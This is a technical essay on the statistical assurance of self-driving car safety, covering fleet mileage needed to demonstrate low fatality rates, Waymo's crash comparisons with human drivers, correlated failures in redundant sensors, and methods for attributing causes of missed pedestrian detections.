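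The loss used to train a network usually measures error, so it reflects harm only indirectly. Suppose that one network misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, all on distant pavements, while another misses only 50, of whom 10 are in the car's path. The second network has half the error rate but is more dangerous. Developers can correct for this by giving dangerous errors a higher loss. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) count the explicit loss as an advantage of machine learning, since training automatically reduces whatever the loss measures. But they consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes for a machine such as a self-driving car, let alone assign a loss to each.

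The uncertainty is harder to deal with. The test images may come from a different distribution than the one the cars will meet, and it may be impossible to identify that distribution. Even a representative sample has gaps where inputs are rare. In those gaps, the model's output depends on its inductive bias, the way its learning method generalizes beyond the examples, and no data exist to check the output. One remedy is to have the model withhold its output when its confidence is low, but Varshney warns that a model's confidence means little in these gaps. A doctor can re-examine a scan that a model has left unclassified, but a car has milliseconds, so Varshney and Alemzadeh see no option there except something like a dead man's switch, which stops the operation in a reasonable manner.

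Varshney contrasts medical diagnosis, where cases are few and errors are grave, with choosing the top story on a news site, where errors do little harm and engineers can average over billions of clicks. An ADS resembles diagnosis in that a single missed pedestrian can be fatal, but it also resembles the news site, because a fleet encounters so many pedestrians that engineers can soon measure its average miss rate in common situations.

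### Day and night driving

Burton's acceptance criterion sets a minimum probability that the system meets its safety contract, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD. Nobody can fully describe those frequencies for driving, so Burton uses a measured failure rate as a proxy, which is the number of failures divided by the number of test cases. This rate weights every test case equally, so engineers have to choose test cases in the proportions they expect on the road.

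Those proportions can decide whether a system passes. Take a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 at night, and a criterion that allows 5 misses in 1,000. These numbers are invented. One fleet carries mostly commuters and meets 10 per cent of its pedestrians at night. Another serves bars and theatres and meets 40 per cent of them at night. Their miss rates per 1,000 pedestrians are

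commuter fleet: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9

evening fleet: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6.

The detector passes in the first fleet and fails in the second, with the same network weights. The result changes when the night share reaches about 21 per cent. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a change in the mix of inputs between testing and use. It also affects fault trees, because an analyst who enters 0.001 for the camera has assumed some mix of driving, even if nobody wrote it down.

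If the shares of day and night are known, the correction is simple. If they are uncertain, engineers can leave a safety margin, as they do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Varshney does this by judging a model by its worst result over all plausible distributions, which here means the detector must pass at a night share of 40 per cent.

Neither method helps with a condition that nobody has thought of, because such a condition has no test cases and no assigned share. How much this matters depends on the target. If the detector always misses people in an unlisted condition that accounts for 1 encounter in 10,000, that condition adds 0.1 misses per 1,000 encounters. This hardly matters for a target of 5 misses per 1,000, but it is 100 times a target of one in a million. Burton makes the related statistical point that a lower target requires a more exact estimate.

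### Miles without a death

Driving on public roads solves part of this problem. A fleet meets all conditions, including those nobody has listed, as often as they occur where it drives, so its crash rate gives each condition the right weight for that place and period. But the worst outcomes are rare, so measuring their rate takes a great deal of driving.

The simplest calculation assumes that a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below r, this probability must be no more than 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

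n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a report for RAND, an American research institute, applied this method to the national rate for human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their inputs as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95 per cent confidence. With these,

n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that Kalra and Paddock cite neither of two similar analyses that aerospace researchers had published more than twenty years earlier.

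Driving the 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent better takes far more driving, 5 billion miles according to a RAND estimate cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the better fleet about 44. The difference of 11 is 1.65 times the standard deviation of a count of 44, which is just enough for 95 per cent confidence in a one-sided test. Even then, a fleet that really was 20 per cent better would pass only about half the time. The same paper criticises RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. That objection is fair for a fleet with one or two fatal crashes, but it matters little when the expected number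 is 44.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since come very close to the 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo. The total was 170.7 million six months earlier. At Waymo's March 2026 pace of around 4 million miles a week, driving the 5 billion miles would take about 24 years.

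Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category, so the formula cannot be applied directly to its 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over this distance, but that rate includes country roads and freeways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison.

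The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes, which are more common. Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes compared with human drivers and the number of crashes avoided. The other figures in this table are calculated from those two. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
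|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault. The reduction is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes where 404 were expected, and smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 where 169 were expected. Waymo's researchers published an earlier peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, at 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction in that comparison too.

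Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, but it publishes the crash identifiers and mileages so that others can repeat the analysis, and outside researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Its researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 64 involving Waymo cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

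The IIHS researchers had to decide which crashes to count. From 2021 to 2024, companies had to report even minor contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers examined 736 reported crashes involving Waymo and its competitors, and judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported to the police if a human had been driving. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

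### The choice of human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with all passenger vehicles on similar roads in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes because police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, and counting only crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are. It also raises the human injury rate because a national estimate suggests that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.

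Each of these choices can be questioned, but none could plausibly account for the whole difference. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82 to about 74 per cent. The benchmark would have to be more than five times the true human rate for there to be no reduction.

Critics object that the average human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some of them think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's figures don't support that claim about braking. By its account, such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up only about a quarter of all crashes, so it could explain a reduction of 12 or 13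 per cent at most. Researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population, and 90 per cent fewer than for the latest generation of cars with driver assistance.

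A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, since nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. The mileage data are also annual averages, so Waymo cannot correct for the time of day. This could somewhat confound the results, because crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo says it is measuring its cars' effect on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers. That is the right comparison for a city that wants fewer injuries, but a sober person deciding whether to ride in a Waymo or drive needs the comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

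Waymo's cars also travel empty between trips, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. But an airbag deploys whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

### Whether a good record can replace an explanation

These results make it reasonable to ask whether anyone needs to know why the software works or fails. Doctors prescribe some drugs on the evidence of trials, without knowing how the drugs work. An explanation doesn't guarantee safety either. Ford's engineers could explain why their cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed, and people still died. A crash count also includes the effects of causes that no analyst has thought of, which a fault tree can't include.

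However, Waymo keeps changing its software, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Waymo's main results pool all driverless miles across software releases. The company replies that most of those miles are recent, because the fleet has grown, and that researchers routinely pool data, for example when they evaluate automatic braking from several manufacturers. Both points are true, but they concern the average effect of the technology, not the safety of the latest release.

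Suppose a release is in use for four weeks and covers 16 million miles. At Waymo's average rates, one would expect about 11 injury crashes in that time and 0.2 crashes with serious injury or death. If the release doubled both rates, one would expect 21 or 22 injury crashes, and the company would probably notice the increase. The expected number of serious crashes would rise only to 0.4, and the most likely count would still be zero. A release that made only serious crashes more likely could therefore be replaced before anyone could detect the change in the statistics.

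New cities raise the same question of whether earlier evidence still applies. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in its San Francisco benchmark, so driving conditions can differ greatly between cities. Waymo's own rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, after only 8.6 million miles, Waymo reports 87 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is good evidence that its performance carries over to similar cities. The IIHS results vary more between cities, with Waymo's rate of all police-reportable crashes 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

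None of the five service areas gets appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Another hundred million miles in Phoenix would narrow the error bars for Phoenix but would not show how the cars perform in snow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) states the general principle that more data help only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observations relate to the claim. To argue that the record will hold in a snowy city, engineers have to explain how snow affects the sensors and the perception network, and test that explanation.

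Waymo also relies on more than its crash record. It decides whether its system is "safe enough" before each release, using a safety case and tests of the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. It says that its crash comparisons are not meant to establish this, and uses the crash data afterwards to check the process. It also uses causal reasoning where crash statistics are insufficient, as with fatal crashes. It points out that its system is designed to avoid speeding and impaired or distracted driving, which are among the leading causes of road deaths. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crash that people cause, but the simulations started from human crashes and so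 could not reveal new kinds that only an ADS would cause.

A defect that causes a new kind of fatal crash could go undetected for a long time. If it killed one person every 300 million miles on average, it would have a 40 per cent chance of causing no deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, it would kill someone about every 75 weeks, or about every seven and a half weeks in a fleet ten times as large. Yet a fleet with no other fatal crashes would have only 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the national rate for human drivers. Less severe defects may not show up in the comparison at all. When Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, for instance, the violations did not count as crashes unless the car hit something.

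Someone who looked only at the aggregate crash record would have no reason to search for the defect in this example, and would go on accepting deaths that engineers could prevent if they found the cause. The crash rate for the whole vehicle is the probability of the top event in the fault tree, so engineers cannot use it to decide whether to improve the camera, the radar or the planner. To estimate the probabilities of the events below the top one, they have to measure how often each component fails and how often several fail together.

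## Redundant sensors that fail for the same reason

In the fault tree for a missed obstacle, the camera and the radar each failed in one encounter in 1,000, and multiplying the two probabilities gave one joint failure in a million. The general rule for an AND gate is

P(C and R) = P(C) × P(R, given C),

where the last term is the probability that the radar fails in those encounters in which the camera fails. An analyst may put the radar's ordinary failure probability there only if the camera's failure gives no information about the radar's. If the radar failed in a tenth of the encounters that defeated the camera, the joint probability would be 0.001 × 0.1, or 100 in a million, although each sensor on its own would still fail only once in 1,000.

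The AND gate is also correct only if either sensor alone can make the car brake. Ford's automatic emergency braking needed the camera and the radar to agree, so a miss by either one kept it from braking. That design protects against false alarms but not misses. A common compromise is to use three sensors and brake when two of them detect something.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It illustrates the value of redundancy with a hypothetical test of three sensors combined by a two-out-of-three vote. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing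 the complete system would require about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the testing by 99 per cent.

Werling and colleagues make this assumption only for a first analysis. Suppose the pedestrian the second sensor missed was also one of the two the third sensor missed. Each sensor would still have missed the same number of pedestrians, but the vote would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate.

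### Shared causes in perception

Using different kinds of sensor removes some shared causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while the radar goes on measuring distances. But radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background, so they are more likely to miss it together. Rain reduces the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so the car tends to detect obstacles late when it needs more room to stop.

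Two sensors with different weaknesses can also fail together when the conditions that trigger those weaknesses occur together. In a hypothetical perception system described by Gansch and colleagues, one sensor is sensitive to occlusion (something partly hiding the object) and the other to dense traffic. A fault tree treats these as independent basic events, but dense traffic causes occlusion, so a crowded street is difficult for both sensors.

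Other shared causes come from the way developers build the system. Software that delays or freezes the data before the fusion step can defeat the redundancy. A calibration fault can also defeat it by putting the sensors' measurements of the same object in different places while each sensor seems to work normally. Two networks can also learn the same mistake from shared training images or labels. To make this less likely, the radar, lidar and camera networks in BMW's example each learn from a separately collected data set. Separate data sets would not help with umbrellas, however, if the teams had collected all three in dry weather.

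Errors also persist from one image to the next. A detector with a 1 per cent miss rate gets the same test score whether it misses each pedestrian in one image in a hundred, at random, or misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every image. The chance of missing a given pedestrian four times in a row is one in a hundred million if the misses are random, but one in a hundred if they persist. Tracking software can bridge the short gaps that random misses leave. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) assumes that images are highly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them, and hardly correlated after ten metres. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes 30 images a second takes about 22 in ten metres. If the assumption holds, which the paper did not test, those 22 images may provide little more information than one.

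### Scenes of unequal difficulty

Even if developers removed every shared component and image, the sensors would still encounter the same scenes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed how shared inputs affect joint failures. They studied critical software, such as flight control, for which separate teams write several versions to the same specification. Their argument also applies to two perception channels, each made up of a sensor and its recognition software.

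Let θ(x) be the probability that a channel fails in scene x. Suppose that this probability is the same for both channels, and that nothing links them except the scene. Within a given scene, the analyst may then multiply, so both channels fail with probability θ(x)². The probability of a joint failure over all driving is the average of these squares, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

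P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence accounts only for the first term. The second is zero only if every scene is equally difficult.

Suppose that 90 per cent of scenes are easy and 10 per cent are hard, with these invented failure probabilities:

| Scenes | Share | One channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
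| All | 100% | 0.00109 | 0.00001 |

An analyst who knows only the overall rate of 0.00109 would square it and predict a joint failure probability of 0.0000012. The true probability is about 8.4 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard scenes. If the first channel has failed, the scene has a 92 per cent chance of being hard, which raises the second channel's failure probability from 0.00109 to about 0.0092.

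Channels that fail often can still fail independently. If every scene were equally hard, with a failure probability of 0.01, the channels would fail nine times as often as in the example, but their failures would be independent. Eckhardt and Lee thought it unlikely that most applications would have equally difficult inputs. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes a similar result that Hughes published for hardware in 1987. For example, when one emergency cooling pump fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps, so an identical pump is more likely to fail too.

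The effect grows with the number of channels. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, each version of a program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs, and a majority vote decides the output. Five versions would bring the system below one failure in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes 17 with the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs. Voting can also make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 per cent of all versions would fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 65 per cent of the time.

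These results are averages over all the versions that teams might have written, so a particular pair can do better and might never fail on the same input. But experiments show more joint failures than independence would produce, as the theory predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, all written by AI coding agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The program was ordinary software, not a perception network.

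### Sensors that fail in different scenes

The formula is less discouraging for channels that find different scenes hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Littlewood later did the same for hardware of different designs. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities of channels A and B in scene x, then

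P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if scenes that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

Suppose one tenth of scenes are hard for the camera and a different tenth are hard for the radar, with the same failure probabilities as before. Each sensor still has an overall failure probability of 0.00109, but the probability that both fail together falls to about 0.0000002. That is less than a fifth of what it would be if the sensors failed independently, and about 1/48 of what it would be if the same scenes were hard for both.

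A small overlap is enough to lose this advantage. If 1 per cent of all scenes are hard for both sensors, and another 9 per cent are hard for each one alone, the joint probability returns to 0.0000012, the value for independent failures. If 2 per cent are hard for both, it is nearly twice that. Littlewood thought negative covariance was unlikely in practice. A camera and a radar are more likely to achieve it than most pairs because they rely on different physical principles, but an occasional scene that is hard for both, such as a stopped vehicle in heavy rain, would be enough to cancel the benefit.

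Developers may also reduce the diversity as they improve the system. If they find a scene that one network handles badly and add similar scenes to the training data of both networks, each may become more reliable while their remaining errors become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses this trade-off for programs debugged after testing.

### Measured correlations between networks

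Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often separately trained networks make errors on the same images, using two small research datasets, one of handwritten letters and one of photographs of animals and machines. A correlation of 0 between two networks' errors means that they fail independently, and 1 means that they always fail on the same images.

When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for the letters and about 0.74 for the photographs. Changing one network's layout, or how its starting weights were chosen, made almost no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.65 for the photographs.

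However, the networks with separate training images were also less accurate. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often both networks in a pair were wrong, assuming the two were equally accurate. For the letters, both were wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time, whether or not the networks shared training images. For the photographs, both were wrong about 22 per cent of the time with shared images and 26 per cent with separate ones. The lower correlation therefore did not reduce joint failures in these experiments.

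Gottschalk and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for shared errors to the loss. A very strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks that each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25, even without a penalty. The angles stood in for different sensors, and they warn that the results do not apply directly to camera, lidar and radar.

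Still, a correlation has to be far below 0.25 before engineers can ignore it. If two channels each fail with a small probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p².

If each channel fails with probability p = 0.001, independent channels fail together about once in a million encounters. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises that to 11, and a correlation of 0.25 raises it to about 250. In the example with 10 per cent hard scenes, the correlation is only 0.008. The networks in the experiments failed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of images, so we cannot infer from them the correlation for networks that fail once in 1,000 encounters.

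Measuring such a small correlation takes a lot of data. Suppose the target is one joint failure in a million encounters. If engineers can assume the sensors fail independently, they need to test each sensor on only about 3,700 encounters without a miss. To show with similar confidence that the correlation is low enough to justify that assumption, they need about 2.7 million encounters, by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula. Testing the complete system directly would take about 3 million, so demonstrating independence statistically saves little data.

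### Common-cause analysis

Safety engineers dealt with shared causes long before cars had perception networks. They give a known cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, its own event in the fault tree. This works well if the cause disables both sensors outright and engineers can estimate how often it occurs. They can also remove many such causes, for instance by giving each sensor its own power supply and processor.

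For shared causes that they cannot list individually, engineers often use a beta factor, the probability that when one channel fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood cites a 1981 hardware study that claimed some data to support values between 0.07 and 0.4. In the obstacle tree, such values would raise the joint failure probability of the camera and the radar from 1 in a million, the result of simply multiplying their separate probabilities, to between about 70 and 400 in a million. The factor can rise as a product improves if developers mostly remove failures that the channels do not share, because shared failures then make up a larger proportion of those that remain. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens.

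Weather and occlusion are harder to treat in this way. Rain makes each sensor more likely to fail, by an amount that depends on how heavy the rain is, but it seldom disables both outright. Werling and colleagues observe that engineers can often reduce such shared influences by using different kinds of sensor, but cannot eliminate them.

An analyst can draw one fault tree for easy scenes and another for hard ones, multiply the channels' failure probabilities within each tree, and weight the results by how common the scenes are. This gives the right answer in the 90-and-10 example, but only because all the hard scenes there are equally hard. Suppose instead that the hard scenes are those with rain, and that each channel fails with probability 0.001 in nine tenths of them and 0.091 in the remaining tenth, where headlights reflect off the wet road. The average failure probability in rain is still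 0.01, so the analyst would still calculate a joint probability of 0.00001. The true figure is about 0.00008, eight times as high.

To find such differences, engineers have to record every sensor's results for the same scenes and look for what the joint failures have in common. Werling and colleagues do part of this on a test track, where they vary factors such as rain and the angle of an obstacle. They advise keeping even a weak factor in the analysis if it affects more than one sensor, and they represent the dependencies in a graph instead of a fault tree. The sensor specialists choose which factors to vary, so a shared cause they have not thought of can still go unnoticed.

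## Why the causes of a perception error are hard to separate

An engineer who has found the scenes in which a perception system fails still has to find out why it fails. The fourth assumption of fault analysis is that a failure can be traced to identifiable causes, as the one in the radar example was traced to eight bits of memory. This is much harder when part of the system is a trained network, as a single missed pedestrian shows.

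### A pedestrian missed at dusk

Suppose that a car with an ADS drives down a residential street at dusk. A man steps out from behind a parked car, which hides him from the waist down. For each camera image, the detection network gives a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian, and the software counts any score of at least 0.5 as a detection. The tracking software reports a pedestrian to the planner only after two detections in a row, so that one false alarm does not make the car brake. In the last six images that would have left time to stop, the scores are

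0.38, 0.44, 0.53, 0.47, 0.52, 0.45.

The third and fifth images count as detections, but they are not consecutive, so the planner learns of the man too late.

The error has at least ten possible causes. To test one, an engineer needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

| Candidate cause | Counterfactual to test |
|---|---|
| Light | The system reports the man in the same scene at noon |
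| Occlusion | It reports him if the parked car is absent |
| Sensor | It reports him with a camera that is more sensitive in low light |
| Missing training examples | It reports him after retraining with more images of half-hidden people at dusk |
| Labels | It reports him after annotators mark the half-hidden people they had overlooked and the network is retrained |
| Loss function | It reports him after retraining with a higher penalty for missed pedestrians |
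| Architecture | It reports him after retraining with a network layout that keeps more detail |
| Random seed | It reports him after retraining on the same data from different starting weights |
| Detection threshold | It reports him if a score of 0.4 counts as a detection |
| Tracking | It reports him if one detection is enough |

The tests differ greatly in the effort they take and in their precision. Engineers can check the threshold and the tracking rule in seconds by running the recorded scores through the changed software. To check the light, the parked car or the camera, they have to stage the scene again or simulate it, and the copy will differ from the original in unintended ways. The other five tests each require a new network.

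### Changes that would each have prevented the miss

With a threshold of 0.4, the second and third images both count as detections, and the tracking software reports the man after the third. It does the same if it needs only one detection. Either change alone would have prevented the miss, and daylight or an empty parking space very likely would have too. Lawyers call a condition a "but-for" cause if the harm would not have happened but for it. This miss may have half a dozen but-for causes, and the test does not rank them.

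A fault tree can represent this situation as an AND gate with many inputs. When the inputs are valves and relays, at least one has usually departed from its specification, so the analyst has a reason to call it the fault. But here the threshold has the value engineers chose, the tracking rule works as they wrote it, and dusk is within the ODD. Which candidate they call the cause depends partly on what they can change and what drawbacks the change would have. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, and fear of false alarms led Uber and Ford to restrict braking.

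### Retraining as a test

Suppose the engineers add 500 images of half-hidden people at dusk and retrain the network, which now gives the man a score of 0.7. They cannot yet tell whether the new images raised the score, because retraining on the old data might also have produced 0.7. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and Salay and colleagues point out that the resulting networks may be very different in structure even if they behave similarly.

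The engineers therefore have to train several networks with and without the extra images. If three of ten networks trained on the old data detect the man, and nine of ten trained with the extra images do, the images appear to raise the chance of detection from about 30 to about 90 per cent. The random seed is also a but-for cause of the original miss, since some other seeds would have prevented it. But the seed has no defect that an engineer could correct, and a seed that works for this man may fail for someone else.

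Retraining can also change the network's behaviour in scenes unrelated to dusk or parked cars. For example, the new network may miss a cyclist whom the old one detected. An engineer who replaces a relay can usually assume that the rest of the circuit is unchanged, but after retraining a network, engineers can be certain of this only for whatever they kept out of the training run.

Looking inside the network is less helpful than reading a program. The wrong radar distance led back to a line of code that someone had written to store a distance. A detection network calculates many intermediate numbers between the image and the score, and no engineer assigned any of them to stand for "poor light" or "legs not visible". Researchers can sometimes find patterns that match such ideas. Salay and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but argue that the structure emerges during training and that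 retraining on a slightly different data set can change it arbitrarily. They made this argument mainly about end-to-end driving models and gave no measurements. If they are right, an explanation of one release may not apply to the next.

### Dividing the blame between dusk and occlusion

Even when the network stays the same, two conditions in the scene can be hard to separate. Suppose that engineers have measured the system's miss rate in all four combinations of light and visibility:

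| | Fully visible | Half hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 2% | 3% |
| Dusk | 3% | 20% |

The miss rate is 2 per cent for a visible pedestrian by day and 20 per cent for a half-hidden one at dusk. Dusk alone or occlusion alone raises it only to 3 per cent. If an analyst adds the two factors one at a time, the first accounts for 1 percentage point of the 18-point rise and the second for 17, whichever order the analyst chooses. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the data favours either order.

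The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here, dusk and occlusion each get (1 + 17) / 2 = 9 points. It is the only rule that satisfies a set of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares add up to the total and that two factors with identical effects get identical shares. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members, and machine-learning researchers now use it to divide a model's output among its inputs.

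However, these conditions describe a fair division, which is a convention. No experiment on this system would produce an effect of 9 points. Better lighting that made dusk as easy as day would lower the miss rate by 17 points for half-hidden pedestrians and by 1 point for visible ones, so an engineer who expects a 9-point improvement will be wrong in both cases. The four measured rates are more useful than the two shares because they show that the problem is the combination of dusk and partial occlusion.

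Asking about one factor at a time also hides how factors combine. *CorrectAD* (2025), for instance, prompts an AI model to judge whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a planner's collision in simulation. If the answer is yes for both the foreground and the weather, we still can't tell whether either would have caused the collision alone.

Measuring the four rates also takes a lot of data. Engineers need roughly 3,800 encounters in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a miss rate of 3 per cent from one of 2 per cent. This example has only two factors, but the first table lists ten candidates. If each could be present or absent, there would be 1,024 combinations. The five candidates that involve retraining would alone require 32 networks, even without any repetition to average out the effects of chance.

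### Conditions that occur together on the road

Engineers who rely on recorded drives do not choose how often dusk coincides with pedestrians being half hidden. Suppose that a tenth of pedestrians are half hidden, both by day and at dusk. The overall miss rate is then 2.1 per cent by day and 4.7 per cent at dusk, a difference of 2.6 points. If residents' parked cars raise the half-hidden share at dusk to 30 per cent, the miss rate at dusk rises to 8.1 per cent and the difference grows to 6 points, although the light and the network are unchanged.

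One remedy is to compare cases that are otherwise similar. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, tested this on a network that outlines pedestrians in simulated street scenes. The network had outlined some of the simulator's pedestrian models less accurately than others. The appearance of those models might be the reason, but they might also have happened to stand further away or behind more cover.

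Their data covered 24,424 pedestrians in 7,394 images. The simulator supplied each pedestrian's distance, visible fraction, and size and position in the image, as well as which pedestrian model was used. They matched each pedestrian of one model with the most similar pedestrian of another, discarded pairs that were too different, and averaged the differences in accuracy within the remaining pairs. If the difference between two models nearly disappears after matching, the model's appearance is probably not the cause. They found that appearance explained the lower accuracy in only some cases. Spending part of the budget on more images of a particular kind of pedestrian should therefore help only if that kind's appearance is what lowers accuracy.

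Matching can only remove the effects of recorded attributes. A simulator records them automatically, but real photographs are seldom labeled with how much of each person is visible. Averaging over matched pairs can also hide an interaction between attributes. In the evening-parking example, an analyst who finds a daytime match for every pedestrian seen at dusk gets an average effect of 5.8 points. Finding a dusk match for every daytime pedestrian gives 2.6 points, because fewer of the daytime pedestrians are half hidden. Gannamaneni and colleagues start from whichever group is smaller. To find the combination that causes the errors, the analyst has to compare dusk with daytime separately for visible and half-hidden pedestrians.

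### Controlled variation in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can vary the light and leave everything else unchanged, which they cannot do on a real street. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well five detection networks recognise a stop sign. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, which produced 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes.

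In each scene, the simulated car approaches the sign at 30 miles an hour and needs 25.55 metres to stop on a dry road. The test requires the five networks' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car is that close. These are some of the results:

| Scene | Distance at which average confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear day, sign fully visible | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 13.5 m |
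| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 12.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 11 to 12 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance alone was enough to make the networks fail the test. On the rainy night, they would have failed even in better weather, so the rain was not a but-for cause of the failure, though it probably delayed recognition a little further. All four failures in the table involve the ambulance, so they do not show the effect of weather alone. Vassilev and colleagues concluded from the full set of scenes, which includes bad weather with an unobstructed sign, that fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings.

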